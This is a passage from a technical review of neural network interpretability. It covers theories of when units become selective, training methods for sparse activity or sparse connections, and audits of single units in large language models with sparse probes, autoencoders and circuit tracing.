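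The two sets of results are hard to reconcile. Bowers and colleagues' comparison is well controlled, since they used the same network in all four conditions, but it covers one artificial task. Lakretz and colleagues' number units keep a subject's number in memory across other nouns, which fits the memory explanation. They also fit the systematic-task explanation, because grammatical number determines the verb form very regularly.

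### What data alone cannot determine

All of these theories assume something about the network, the data or the task. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no method can be guaranteed to separate the factors underlying unlabelled data without built-in assumptions about both the model and the data.

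The argument is again about rotation. Suppose two independent factors a and b each follow a standard bell curve, and some process turns them into the data. The mixtures (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2 are also independent and follow the same bell curve, and a process that first undoes the mixing can produce the same data from them. The data alone therefore cannot determine whether the true factors are a and b or the mixtures. The same ambiguity arises for independent factors with other continuous distributions, because one can stretch each factor into a bell curve, rotate, and stretch the results back.

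In their experiments, Locatello and colleagues also found that they could not pick out the well-disentangled models without some labels. More disentangled models also did not seem to need less data to learn further tasks. This weakens a common argument for disentanglement, though it doesn't bear on whether such models are easier for people to understand.

The proof rules out a guarantee that a network will learn separate units for separate factors, but a network may well do so if its architecture, training penalty or data favour them. For instance, tense and number each take only the values −1 and 1, while their rotated mixtures take three values. If a learner could assume that factors have two values and that the data mix them by weighted sums, it could distinguish the factors from their mixtures. Translation models also get indirect supervision from the target language, as the unit for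 Spanish gender in an English encoder shows.

The theories and simulations make the following predictions about single units:

| Condition | Predicted effect on units | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sums only, with no operation on single units | No reason for features to line up with units | Elhage and colleagues |
| A rectifier or gate acting on each unit | Selective units become possible but not certain | Elhage and colleagues |
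| More features than units, each of them rare | More polysemantic units | Elhage and colleagues |
| A feature much more important than the rest | A dimension of its own, though not necessarily a unit | Scherlis and colleagues |
| Random starting weights with an L1 penalty on activations | Some polysemantic units even when there are enough units for all features | Lecomte and colleagues |
| No negative activations, and a cost for activity | More selective units | Whittington and colleagues |
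| The same constraints, with factors that reach all combinations of extremes | Separate units for each factor, even if the factors are correlated | Dorrell and colleagues |
| Several items in memory and a large vocabulary | More selective units, although Martin found no such effect of memory load | Bowers and colleagues |
| Similar inputs belong to the same class | More selective units | Martin |
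| Unlabelled data and no built-in assumptions | No guarantee that units separate the factors | Locatello and colleagues |

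## Training networks for sparse activity or sparse connections

Researchers can test some of these predictions by changing one part of a network's training or architecture and checking whether its units become easier to interpret. They need to measure interpretability directly, rather than infer it from sparsity, because ordinary training already makes activations sparse.

### Sparse activity without a penalty

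Li and colleagues trained T5, a Google encoder-decoder transformer, to fill in missing stretches of text. The base version has 24 layers, each with 3,072 rectified MLP units. The random initial weights give about half the units a positive input, so about half are active on any token. By the end of training, an average of 2.7 percent of units were active on each token, or 83 per layer, although the training objective did not penalize activity. Individual layers ranged from 1.1 to 12.0 percent.

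Li and colleagues found that every unit in the first encoder layer of a trained T5 was active on some tokens, and about 93.5 percent were active on fewer than one token in ten. This rules out the possibility that the layer's average came from a few units that are always on and many that are never on.

"The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon" looked for the cause of sparse activity by training vision transformers on meaningless data. Fewer than 10 percent of the units in any layer were active when every image had a random label, or when the labels were kept and the images were replaced with random pixels. In a third run, both pixels and labels were random and no example appeared twice, so there was nothing to learn. Some middle layers then had 10 to 20 percent of their units active, still far below half, and the first four layers were even sparser than with real images. Units in this third network cannot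 track anything useful for the task, yet they are inactive most of the time, so sparse activity alone is not evidence that a unit has a meaning.

Li and colleagues suggest that the sparsity comes from the first steps of training. Let aᵢ be the activation of unit i, vᵢ the vector it adds to the output, and y the target. The squared error is ½‖Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ − y‖², and its slope with respect to aᵢ is

vᵢ · (Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ − y)

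At the start of training, the output vectors are random with mean zero, and are unrelated to one another and to the target. Every term therefore averages to zero except aᵢ‖vᵢ‖², which is positive for an active unit. The unit only adds noise at this stage, so lowering its activation reduces the error on average. This argument no longer applies once the output vectors have adapted to the targets. In T5, the share of active units fell early in training and then levelled off.

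Networks can also be trained to have sparse activity with little loss of performance. Li and colleagues kept only the k highest activations in each MLP layer and set the rest to zero. T5 performed almost as well with k = 64, about 2 percent of the base version's units. A vision transformer with k = 128 matched the ordinary one on clean data and was more accurate when 80 percent of the training labels were random (30.8 against 25.4 percent). Li and colleagues did not examine whether these models' units were easier to interpret.

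### The softmax linear unit

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, designed an activation function specifically to make units readable. Many transformers use a function called GeLU, which is close to x · σ(1.7x), so each unit's output depends only on its own sum. The Anthropic team replaced the sigmoid with a softmax over the whole layer:

SoLU(x) = x ⊙ softmax(x)

The units now compete, because a large value in one unit reduces the softmax weights of all the others. With four units, the function gives these results:

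| Input | Softmax weights | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0, 0 | 0.95, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | 3.79, 0, 0, 0 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
| 4, 1, 4, 1 | 0.48, 0.02, 0.48, 0.02 | 1.91, 0.02, 1.91, 0.02 |

The first two inputs both have length 4, but their outputs have lengths of 3.79 and 1. A feature in a single unit keeps almost all of its strength, while one spread evenly over four units loses three quarters.

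Using the SoLU activation function alone made models perform like ordinary ones 30 to 50 percent smaller. Elhage and colleagues recovered the lost performance by adding layer normalization after the activation function, which subtracts the mean of the layer's values and divides by their standard deviation. With this addition, SoLU models of up to about 50 billion parameters performed like ordinary models 0.95 to 1.05 times their size.

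To measure readability, some of the team rated units without knowing which model they came from. For each unit, they saw about 20 passages that strongly activated it and had one to two minutes to find a single rule that explained at least 80 percent of the strongest activations. They rated 60 units from a SoLU model and 60 from an ordinary model at each of five sizes. In models with 1 to 40 layers, about 60 percent of the SoLU units were readable, compared with about 35 percent of the ordinary units. In the 64-layer models, the shares were 42 percent (25 units) for SoLU and 33 percent (20 units) for the ordinary model, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

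The normalization may explain some of the gain, since a 16-layer model with normalization but without SoLU scored about halfway between the other two. It also makes the model harder to interpret, because it lets the rest of the network use features whose activations SoLU has made very small. For example, outputs of 2, 0, 2, 0 and 0.02, 0, 0.02, 0 both become 1, −1, 1, −1 after normalization. Elhage and colleagues suspect that superposition continues in these small activations and that the recovery in performance depends partly on it.

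One of them checked this for a unit that seems to respond to "left" and "right", especially when they describe parts of the body. He sorted about a thousand examples and found that unrelated text was much more common among weak activations after normalization than before it. The check covered only one unit and was not blinded, but the result fits the suspicion.

Like other lists of top examples, the passages shown to raters could also miss a unit's weaker meanings, and SoLU makes this problem worse by widening the gap between strong and weak activations. In a later note, Elhage and colleagues call top examples a poor guide for designing selective models, largely for this reason. One rater, who was less willing to ignore weak activations, found a larger improvement than the others, from about 20 to 60 percent. But that rater still saw activations only before the normalization, so the result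 doesn't show what the rest of the network receives.

Some of the units they found are nevertheless quite specific. Separate units respond to the word "die" in German, in Dutch and in Afrikaans, and a unit in a middle layer responds to numbers only when they count people. In a one-layer model, one unit responds to base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. Its output weights are consistent with this, because when the unit is active they raise the probability of jumbled strings of mixed-case letters and lower that of common English words.

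### Equal performance with different units

SoLU changes the function a layer computes, so its units could differ because the models solve the task differently. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger kept the task and architecture fixed and changed only the training. They used a fixed random mixture to compress 512 features into 64 numbers, and the network had to restore the features using 1,024 rectified units. Each feature was present in 1 example out of 64, so each example contained about eight features.

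They scored each unit by presenting each feature alone and dividing the unit's strongest response by the sum of its responses to all the features. Responses of 2, 0 and 0 give a score of 1, and responses of 2, 1 and 1 give 0.5. They counted units scoring above 0.999 as selective.

Networks trained with larger steps ended up with many more selective units but the same loss. With the largest steps, 503 of the 512 features had one selective unit each, five had two, and the other four had nearly selective units. With small steps, most units responded to many features. The selective units had negative offsets, which help to block interference. For example, if a unit's sum is 1 when its own feature is present and 0.2 when only overlapping features are, an offset of −0.5 changes these sums to 0.5 and −0.3, and the rectifier then changes the −0.3 to 0.

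Jermyn and colleagues therefore started all the offsets near −1. This kept every unit inactive, so at first the networks had no error signal to learn from. They let the offsets shrink slowly towards zero until units began to respond, and stopped the shrinking for the second half of training. The networks then found highly selective solutions even with small steps. An L1 penalty on the activations produced similar selectivity.

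About 65 polysemantic units remained, one more than the number of inputs. Jermyn and colleagues worked out that these units together produce a rough linear estimate of all the features, which the selective units then refine. A researcher who examined only the selective units would miss this part of the computation.

The more selective networks had slightly higher losses than the others when they had 256 to 512 units for the 512 features, and slightly lower losses when they had more than 512. This fits the theory of superposition, but polysemantic units also formed in the networks with 1,024 units, which had enough for each feature to have its own, as they did in the experiments of Lecomte and colleagues.

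### Transformers with few connections

Adding units to a layer increases the computation it requires. Jermyn and colleagues tried to offset this by removing connections at random before training, but the loss rose so much that fully connected layers did better for the same computation. Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, instead chose which connections to keep during training.

They trained GPT-2-style transformers on Python code. After every training step, they kept the weights with the largest absolute values in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They began with all weights in use and gradually lowered the number they kept, usually over the first half of training. Weights at zero still received updates, so they could become nonzero again. Suppose two of four weights may be nonzero, and the four are currently 0.9, −0.4, 0 and 0. If an update changes them to 0.8, −0.3, 0.1 and 0.5, the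 method keeps 0.8 and 0.5 and sets the other two to zero. Real updates are much smaller.

Their main measure of readability is the size of the circuit, their term for the part of the network that performs a given task. They wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations, such as a single or a double closing quote. For each task, they put a switch on every unit, attention channel and connection point with the residual stream, and trained the switches to minimize the prediction error plus a penalty on the number left on. They held the switched-off parts at their mean activation. They also kept the remaining weights fixed, apart from a final rescaling of the output scores, so the circuit had to exist already. Voita and colleagues had let the remaining weights adapt when they pruned translation heads.

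Circuits in sparse models had about one sixteenth as many connections as circuits in dense models with the same prediction loss on code. Removing a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact severely impaired performance on the task, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

#### The circuit that closes a string

In one task, a string begins with `("` or `('` and must end with the matching quote. Two units in the first MLP layer process the opening token. One detects any opening quote, and the other has a positive value for a double quote and a negative value for a single one. The following values are simplified:

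| Token | Quote detector | Quote type |
|---|---|---|
| `("` | 1 | 1 |
| `('` | 1 | −1 |
| Any other token | 0 | 0 |

A later attention head uses the detector as its key, the quote type as its value, and a nearly constant query. If the query is 8 and there are 100 other tokens, the opening quote receives e⁸/(e⁸ + 100), or 97 percent of the attention. The head then outputs about 0.97 × 1 for a double quote, which raises the score of `")` and lowers that of `')`, and about −0.97 for a single quote, which has the opposite effect. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

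To test whether the query can be treated as constant, Gao and colleagues fixed it at one value across the training data. This increased the loss by less than a fifth as much as setting the query to zero. They also looked at activations on ordinary code, outside the task. The head's output node was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. It resembles the quotation unit that Karpathy and colleagues found in an LSTM, but Gao and colleagues could also identify the connections that produce it. They chose this node as a clear example, and other nodes in their circuits are less selective.

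#### Predicting mistakes

A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages an open-bracket signal over all the preceding tokens, and a later head detects whether the average is high enough for a nested list. Two open brackets give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.05 over 40. Gao and colleagues therefore expected the model to treat long nested lists as flat, and it did. They also got it to close a flat list with two brackets by putting unmatched open brackets in an earlier comment.

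This is better evidence than ablation alone, because the explanation predicted errors on new kinds of input. These errors occurred in the full model as well as the pruned circuit. Dense models of similar ability also had trouble with long lists, which suggests that they use a similar method.

The bracket circuit also shows the limits of the approach. The six channels in the simplified account have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and parts left out of that account add another 1,217. The string circuit's four main components have only 41 connections. For more complex tasks, concepts were often still spread over several nodes that also did other things, though less than in dense models. A researcher needed about a day to analyse each of the three studied circuits by hand.

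Circuit size is an indirect measure of whether units are selective. Gao and colleagues describe randomly chosen nodes as somewhat interpretable, but they did not compare them with nodes from dense models in a blinded rating. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights in one of these code models, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70M. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models are interpretable, far more than in dense ones.

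#### Capability, cost and existing models

Keeping fewer nonzero weights makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights makes circuits smaller and predictions better. However, when Gao and colleagues presented the work at the ICML conference in 2026, they said it was still a challenge to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability.

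A sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as a dense model of similar ability, partly because graphics processors get most of their speed from circuits that multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't form such blocks. On Nvidia's H100, these circuits perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Gao and colleagues therefore doubt that anyone will train frontier models this way. They hope to build a fully interpretable model about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. In a comment on their announcement, Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to much larger circuits, such as those for a model's high-level goals.

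They also tried to explain an existing dense model by training a sparse model alongside it. Before every attention and MLP layer, translators called bridges convert each model's activations into the other's. They trained for accurate conversion and also for a mixed model, which switches from one network to the other partway through, to match the dense model's predictions. A researcher can then change an interpretable node in the sparse model and apply the converted change to the dense one.

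In a four-layer dense model, changing the node for quote type from its double-quote value to its single-quote value sharply raised the probability of a single closing quote. Another test changed a node that marks lines beginning with "if", "while" or "except", which should end in a colon. This raised the probability of a colon, but less steeply. Both nodes were hand-picked, and the models were small. A bridge also converts a change in one sparse node into a change across many dense units, so it finds a direction in the dense model but doesn't show that any individual dense unit is selective.

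### Limiting the information in recurrent units

A recurrent unit with few connections can still mix several quantities in the value it carries from step to step. In the 2023 paper *Cognitive Model Discovery via Disentangled RNNs*, Miller, Eckstein and colleagues restricted the information that units carry. They trained a network to predict an animal's choices so that they could read the animal's decision-making strategy from the network's units.

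Their networks have five units, and each unit's value z passes through a noisy channel before the next step. The network receives mz plus random noise with standard deviation s, where training sets both m and s. The penalty for each step measures how far this signal is from pure noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1:

penalty = ½(m²z² + s² − 1) − ln s

With m = 0 and s = 1, the penalty is zero, but the channel carries no information about z. With m = 1, s = 0.1 and z = 1, the signal is clear and the penalty is 2.3. Training minimizes

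prediction error + β × (sum of all penalties)

so a channel stays open only if its information improves the predictions enough to cover the cost. Each unit also has its own small network for computing its next value, and each input to that network passes through another noisy channel. Remembering a quantity and reading it both carry a cost.

Miller and colleagues first used artificial agents whose strategies they knew. On each trial, an agent chose left or right and might receive a reward, with probabilities that drifted over time. One agent kept a running estimate of the value of each side. After a choice, it updated only the chosen side:

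new estimate = 0.7 × old estimate + 0.3 × reward

If the estimate for the left side is 0.5, a reward of 1 on the left raises it to 0.65 and no reward lowers it to 0.35, while the estimate for the right stays the same. The trained network opened two of its five units, and each closely followed one of the two estimates, changing only after a choice of that side.

The agent's choice depends only on the difference between the estimates, so a network could instead store their sum and difference, which is the 45-degree rotation from the example of tense and number. But after the agent chooses the left side, updating the difference requires the left estimate, which can be recovered only from the sum and difference together. Each unit would therefore need input from the other, which the penalty discourages. The penalty thus favors the original axes over the rotated ones.

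The second agent tracked how often it was rewarded, regardless of side, and its preference for left or right. The network again used two units. One took only the rewards as input, and the other took the choice, the reward and the first unit's value, as in the agent's own rules. The method also recovered the strategy of an artificial agent that decides by adding up pulses on its left and right.

For 20 rats on the two-choice task, networks with a fairly weak penalty predicted choices about as well as LSTMs and slightly better than the best hand-built model. The number of units in use depended on β. In one rat's data, the strongest penalty left a single open unit, which mixed seeking rewards with repeating earlier choices. A weaker penalty added a unit for repetition alone, and a still weaker one added a third, very slow unit. Too strong a constraint can therefore make a unit polysemantic,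 much as removing too many attention heads gave some of the remaining heads a second role.

Real animals have no known strategy to check the units against, and Miller and colleagues treat the recovered rules as hypotheses for further experiments. The method also needs large datasets, and training a network of five units took between four and fifty hours. *Disentangling Interpretable Cognitive Variables That Support Human Generalization* extends the method to a harder task performed by people. The network was trained first on artificial data from a hand-built model, then on data from 41 people in a brain scanner, and a small set of its units matched the task's abstract structure. Google DeepMind's code for these networks also includes a version that accounts for differences between individuals.

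Researchers can also limit the number of units directly. *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* reports that, across six tasks, networks that often had just one to four units predicted the choices of individual animals and people better than classical models did. With so few units, a researcher can plot how each state changes after a choice and a reward. However, using few units doesn't by itself make each unit represent a separate quantity.

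### What controlled training adds

The methods restrict different things, and their results are on different scales:

| Method | What becomes sparse | Measured gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rectified transformer (Li and colleagues) | Activations, without a penalty | Active units fall from about 50% to 2.7%; readability not measured | None |
| Softmax linear unit (Elhage and colleagues) | Large activations, in a few units | Readable units rise from about 35% to 60%, but only from 33% to 42% in the largest model | Little or no loss of performance, but possibly hidden features |
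| Negative starting offsets (Jermyn and colleagues) | Activations | Up to about one selective unit per feature in toy models | More units; slightly higher loss when units are scarce |
| Weight-sparse transformer (Gao and colleagues) | Connections, and to a lesser extent activations | Circuits about 16 times smaller | 100 to 1,000 times the computation |
| Disentangled recurrent network (Miller and colleagues) | Information that units carry and read | Recovers the variables of known agents | Hours of training for five units, and large datasets |

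We can't tell from a trained network with few selective units whether the task requires mixed units or training just happened to produce them. Jermyn and colleagues could tell because they trained the same network on the same task and got very different units at the same loss, so good performance doesn't determine how readable a network is. Consistent with this, Leavitt and Morcos reduced selectivity in image classifiers without losing accuracy.

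Controlled training also lets researchers separate causes that occur together in ordinary models. The network that Li and colleagues trained on noise had sparse activity even though it had nothing to represent. The 16-layer model with normalization alone showed that SoLU did not cause the whole improvement in ratings. In the toy models and the artificial agents, the researchers knew every quantity that the network needed, so they could check for missing features. Nobody has such a list for natural language, so rating individual units cannot show how much of a language model's computation those units leave out.

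A sparsity constraint can change how a network solves its task as well as where it stores the solution, so a readable unit in a sparse model is only indirect evidence about an ordinary model. The shared errors on long lists and the two bridge experiments give some reason to expect that sparse and ordinary models use similar methods, but only for simple Python tasks. None of these experiments trained a translation model to have selective units, so they don't show how selective such a model's units could become without making its translations worse.

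## Audits of single units in current large language models

Developers train large language models to predict text, without the constraints that made units more selective in the controlled experiments. Published estimates of the share of units a person can understand range from under 2 percent in 2023 to about 90 percent in 2026. The two figures are based on different models and different definitions of "understand".

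### Why researchers left units for learned directions

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, used sparse probes, which may use at most k of a layer's units, to search for selective units. If a probe with k = 1 predicts a property well, one unit carries it. If accuracy keeps rising with k, several units share the property, or it consists of several narrower ones. For small k, they used an algorithm that provably finds the best set among the candidate units, which avoids the weak rankings that Antverg and Belinkov had warned about. They tested more than 100 properties in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

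In the early layers, many units distinguished a compound such as "social security" almost perfectly from other pairs containing "social" or "security". On a wider range of text, the same units also responded to many unrelated phrases. One unit in the smallest model responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". Yet the sum of three such units picked out "social security" almost perfectly. This can happen if, for example, three units each have an activation of 1 for "social security" and for 20 other phrases, and no other phrase activates more than one of them. Their sum is then 3 for "social security" and at most 1 for anything else. Only one two-word phrase can end at a given word, so these features never occur together, and superposition causes the least interference between such features.

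The middle layers contained units that responded to whole contexts. One was active on French text, and another was active on the word "return" only in Go code. Ablating a single unit raised the loss on French text by 8 percent in the 70-million-parameter model, which has about 12,000 MLP units, but by only 0.2 percent in the largest model, which has about 524,000. A unit in a large model can therefore be just as selective as one in a small model but have far less effect on the loss.

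Gurnee and colleagues also show how a high score can mislead. One unit detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score above 0.95, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations, and the rest came from section headings. The score was high because few of the counterexamples came from headings. For example, in a test set of 1,000 words from titles and 1,000 random words, including 10 from headings, a unit that responds equally to titles and headings would score 0.995.

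In the same year, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI automated the interpretation of units by having GPT-4 describe units in an older model, GPT-2 XL, from text that activated them. A model then predicted each unit's activations on other text from the description alone, and the score was the correlation between predicted and actual activations. Cammarata, who started the project, recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that it found about 1.7 percent of units interpretable by its most generous measure.

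Human ratings also suggested that single units are hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a one-layer transformer with 512 rectified MLP units. One unit responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A blinded rater scored units using examples from the whole range of activations, not only the top ones. On a scale up to 14, the median unit scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

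The Anthropic team had first tried to prevent polysemantic units by making activations sparse, in the extreme case allowing only one active unit at a time. This ruled out superposition, but the units were still polysemantic because such units can give a lower cross-entropy loss, which language models are trained to minimize. For example, suppose a model has one on-off unit and sees four equally common contexts, A to D, each followed by its own word. If the unit is on only for A, the model gets A right but has to guess among three words otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, or 0.82. If the unit is on for both A and B, the model always has to guess between two words, which lowers the loss to ln 2, or 0.69.

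Bricken and colleagues therefore left the model alone and trained a sparse autoencoder on its activations. For a list of activations x, it computes

fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)

x′ = b + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ

and training minimizes

‖x − x′‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

Here eᵢ is a learned pattern that detects entry i of the dictionary, dᵢ is the direction that the entry contributes, and b and cᵢ are offsets. The squared error trains the autoencoder to reproduce the activations, and the L1 penalty trains it to use few active entries. Every dᵢ has length 1, because otherwise the autoencoder could lower the penalty without using fewer entries, by halving each fᵢ and doubling each dᵢ.

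Suppose a layer has two units and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). Activations of 0.71 and 0.71 can come from the first two entries, with a total activity of 1.41, or from the third alone, with an activity of 1. Both reproduce the activations exactly, but the third has a lower penalty, so the loss favours it even if the text contains the first two features together. The shortest description therefore does not always match how the model computes.

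Bricken and colleagues obtained 4,096 directions from the 512 units, and the median score in a sample of these directions was 12. One direction responds to DNA sequences, which make up only a tiny part of the text that activates the most similar unit. When the team replaced the layer's activations with the autoencoder's output, the model kept 79 percent of the layer's contribution to prediction. A dictionary of 131,072 directions, trained with a different penalty, kept 94.5 percent.

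The number of features a layer seems to have depends partly on the size of the dictionary. With 512 entries, one feature responded to base64 strings. With 4,096 entries, three did, one mainly to letters, one to digits and one to base64 that encodes readable text. Still, the gap between 0 and 12 was large, and researchers largely moved from studying units to studying learned directions.

### A circuit for subject-verb agreement

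In January 2026, Arora and colleagues argued that comparisons between units and autoencoders had used the wrong units. Earlier work on circuits had used the output that an MLP layer adds to the residual stream after the down projection. Arora and colleagues used the hidden units before the down projection, which, unlike the output, have a privileged basis.

They compared the options on Llama-3.1-8B with incomplete sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", which the model should continue with "have" and not "has". For each of four sentence types, they scored every component on 300 pairs of singular and plural sentences, kept the highest-scoring ones as the circuit, and tested it on 40 new pairs. In the test, they fixed everything outside the circuit at its mean activation. They then calculated

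faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing))

where m is the model's average preference for the correct verb, and "nothing" means that all components are at their means. If the preference is 4 in the full model, 0 with everything at its mean and 3.6 with the circuit intact, faithfulness is 0.9. A second measure, called completeness, applies the same formula after ablating the circuit and keeping the rest. It should be close to 0, since otherwise the rest of the model can do the task too.

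Testing hundreds of thousands of units one by one would be slow, so the researchers estimated each unit's effect by

(activation on this sentence − activation on the paired sentence) × slope

where the slope is the rate at which m changes with the unit's activation. Because the slope itself varies with the activation, the usual method, integrated gradients, averages it over several points between the two sentences. This takes many passes through the model and gives noisy results in deep networks. Arora and colleagues used a method called RelP, which needs only one pass. It freezes the nonlinear parts of the model at the values they have on the given sentence, so that what remains is nearly a weighted sum. In Swish, for example, it treats the factor σ(z) as a constant.

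Gated units multiply two numbers, so they need one more correction. If the numbers are 2 and 3, the unit's value is 6. Multiplying each number by its slope gives 2 × 3 and 3 × 2, so the contributions add up to 12. RelP halves them, which brings the total back to 6.

Circuits made of hidden units were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of the down projection's outputs. With RelP, around 200 units gave almost perfect faithfulness and completeness, about as good as autoencoder directions. Arora and colleagues consider a circuit of about 100 units enough to control the model's choice, counting a unit separately at each word position. Results on two Gemma 2 models were similar.

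The 100-fold difference is good evidence for the theory of privileged bases in a large model, since both sets of numbers come from the same layer but the gate acts individually on the numbers in only one set. It is weaker evidence that each unit has a single meaning, because a small set of units can control a verb even if every unit in it also does other things.

Some units in these circuits have an interpretable connection to the task. One responds to plural nouns in several languages. Another has negative activations on plural subjects in English and positive ones, less cleanly, on plural forms of "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese. A third is positive on the English pronoun "it" and negative on various Russian nouns and pronouns. Units like the last two are hard to classify as selective or polysemantic because their positive and negative activations seem to serve different functions.

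The team also traced how the chat version of the model answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The method found 257 important units, from which the researchers picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Scaling the activations of five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in the expected way. For example, when the "Texas" group was suppressed, the model named the capital of another state. On most of 50 similar questions, changing a single "say a capital" unit switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

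The single-unit result is more convincing because the same unit had the same effect across many questions. The six groups depend on a manual selection that left out more than 90 percent of the circuit. Arora and colleagues write that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many units for a person to interpret easily.

### What the Goodfire percentages measure

Cammarata's essay, published by Goodfire in October 2026, makes a much broader claim, which it explicitly presents as an informal working hypothesis. It treats each sign of a unit's activation, positive or negative, as a separate pole. Its main estimate, from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, is that about 90 percent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 percent have two related jobs, and Cammarata and colleagues do not yet understand the other 2 to 4 percent. They found similar results in models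 with up to trillions of parameters.

Counting poles suits gated units, but it doesn't measure how many units have a single meaning. A polysemantic unit that is positive for Basque and negative for chemical formulas would count as two clean poles. So even if 90 percent of poles are clean, the share of units with a single meaning could be a good deal lower.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemantic cases to recursive generalization, in which a unit's role branches out during training. One unit first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the fully trained unit might conclude that it combined two unrelated things. Under recursive generalization, each new role grows out of an old one, whereas under superposition a unit's roles need have nothing in common, as long as they rarely occur together.

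A person can connect almost any two phrases through enough intermediate steps. Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators found patterns in the top sentences for random directions as often as in those for units. A list of what a trained unit responds to is therefore weak evidence for either explanation. Copies of the model saved during training can show whether the unit responded to "diy" before "do it yourself". Cammarata reports tracking units through training this way and finding the pattern in every case examined.

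The percentages also depend on how far down the range of activations one looks. One unit's strongest activations concern the Titanic, and its weaker ones include other voyages and steam engines. Some of its activations seemed unrelated but came just before the word "boat", which the analysis tool had missed because it analyzed only the preceding text. Cammarata acknowledges that the estimate depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as a single thing, and advises against taking any one score too seriously.

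Image classifiers offer a better controlled comparison than language models, which differ in both architecture and data. When Cammarata and others first studied the image classifier InceptionV1, they found almost no interpretable units in its last layer. Cammarata then trained versions with later architectural improvements but the same size and training data, and judged 99 to 100 percent of the units in that layer easy to interpret. This suggests that the original network's architecture, not a shortage of units, made its last layer hard to interpret. It doesn't show that architecture has the same effect in language models.

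*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to the essay, studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLPs, called experts, instead of one large one, and a router sends each token to only a few of them.

Their best-known result is that setting the weakest 92.2 percent of activations in the chosen experts to zero for each token raised the model's loss by 2.9 percent. A loss of 2.0, for example, would rise to about 2.06, and the typical probability of the correct token would fall by about 6 percent. The model's predictions therefore depend mostly on the strongest activations. But Li and colleagues also found sparse activations in a network trained on pure noise, so sparsity doesn't show that the strong activations mean anything to a person.

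To study what a unit means, Tigges and colleagues traced which components drive its activation and which later components use it, then grouped activations with similar connections into what they call modes. Most units have one mode, or one that matters far more than the others. A unit for Colorado, for instance, has a rare second mode for tornadoes. This approach can reveal that activations on texts about different topics serve the same function, which a list of top examples might hide. Tigges and colleagues accept that some units are genuinely polysemantic.

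They also had AI agents write a description of each unit and tested the descriptions in three ways. In one test, a model used the description to predict whether the unit would be active on a passage, and was right 95 percent of the time when the alternatives were random texts. This test is easy because few random passages are close to the unit's topic. For the Colorado unit, "places in the American West" would do nearly as well as "Colorado", since few random passages mention either. Even at this accuracy, most predicted activations could be wrong if the unit is rarely active. If a unit is active on 1 passage in 100, and the model classifies 95 percent of both active and inactive passages correctly, only 16 percent of the passages it flags will activate the unit.

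In another test, the researchers removed a unit and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description, token by token. This repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage. This test is harder than the 95 percent one because the predicted values have to be good enough for the rest of the model to use. In the third test, agents used the descriptions to write text that activated units more strongly than any text in a collection of 10 billion tokens. An agent could hardly do this without some information about what activates the unit, though it might find only one of several things that do.

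These tests support the view that short descriptions capture much of what units do when they are strongly active. Tigges and colleagues attribute most of a unit's influence to the top and bottom 3 percent of its activations, where their descriptions are also most precise. The difference between 90 percent and the 1.7 percent reported in 2023 does not measure progress, because the older project studied a different model, scored whole units instead of poles, and used weaker tools to write its descriptions.

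### Reading a unit by what it adds

Understanding a unit requires knowing both which texts activate it and what vector it adds to the residual stream. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, starts from the vector. One unit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active in a prompt about the password cracker John the Ripper and in an unrelated prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both, it pushes the model towards the word "John". An automated description based on the texts that activate the unit doesn't mention the name.

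One can read an output vector in the last layer by comparing it directly with the vectors for words, as Ruiz Wilson did for a translation model. The rest of the network still transforms vectors from earlier layers, so Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens, introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026). The J stands for Jacobian, a table of how much each number later in a network changes per small change in each earlier number. The J-lens averages these tables over many positions in many texts to get one fixed table per layer, which translates a vector into the concepts that the model becomes ready to put into words.

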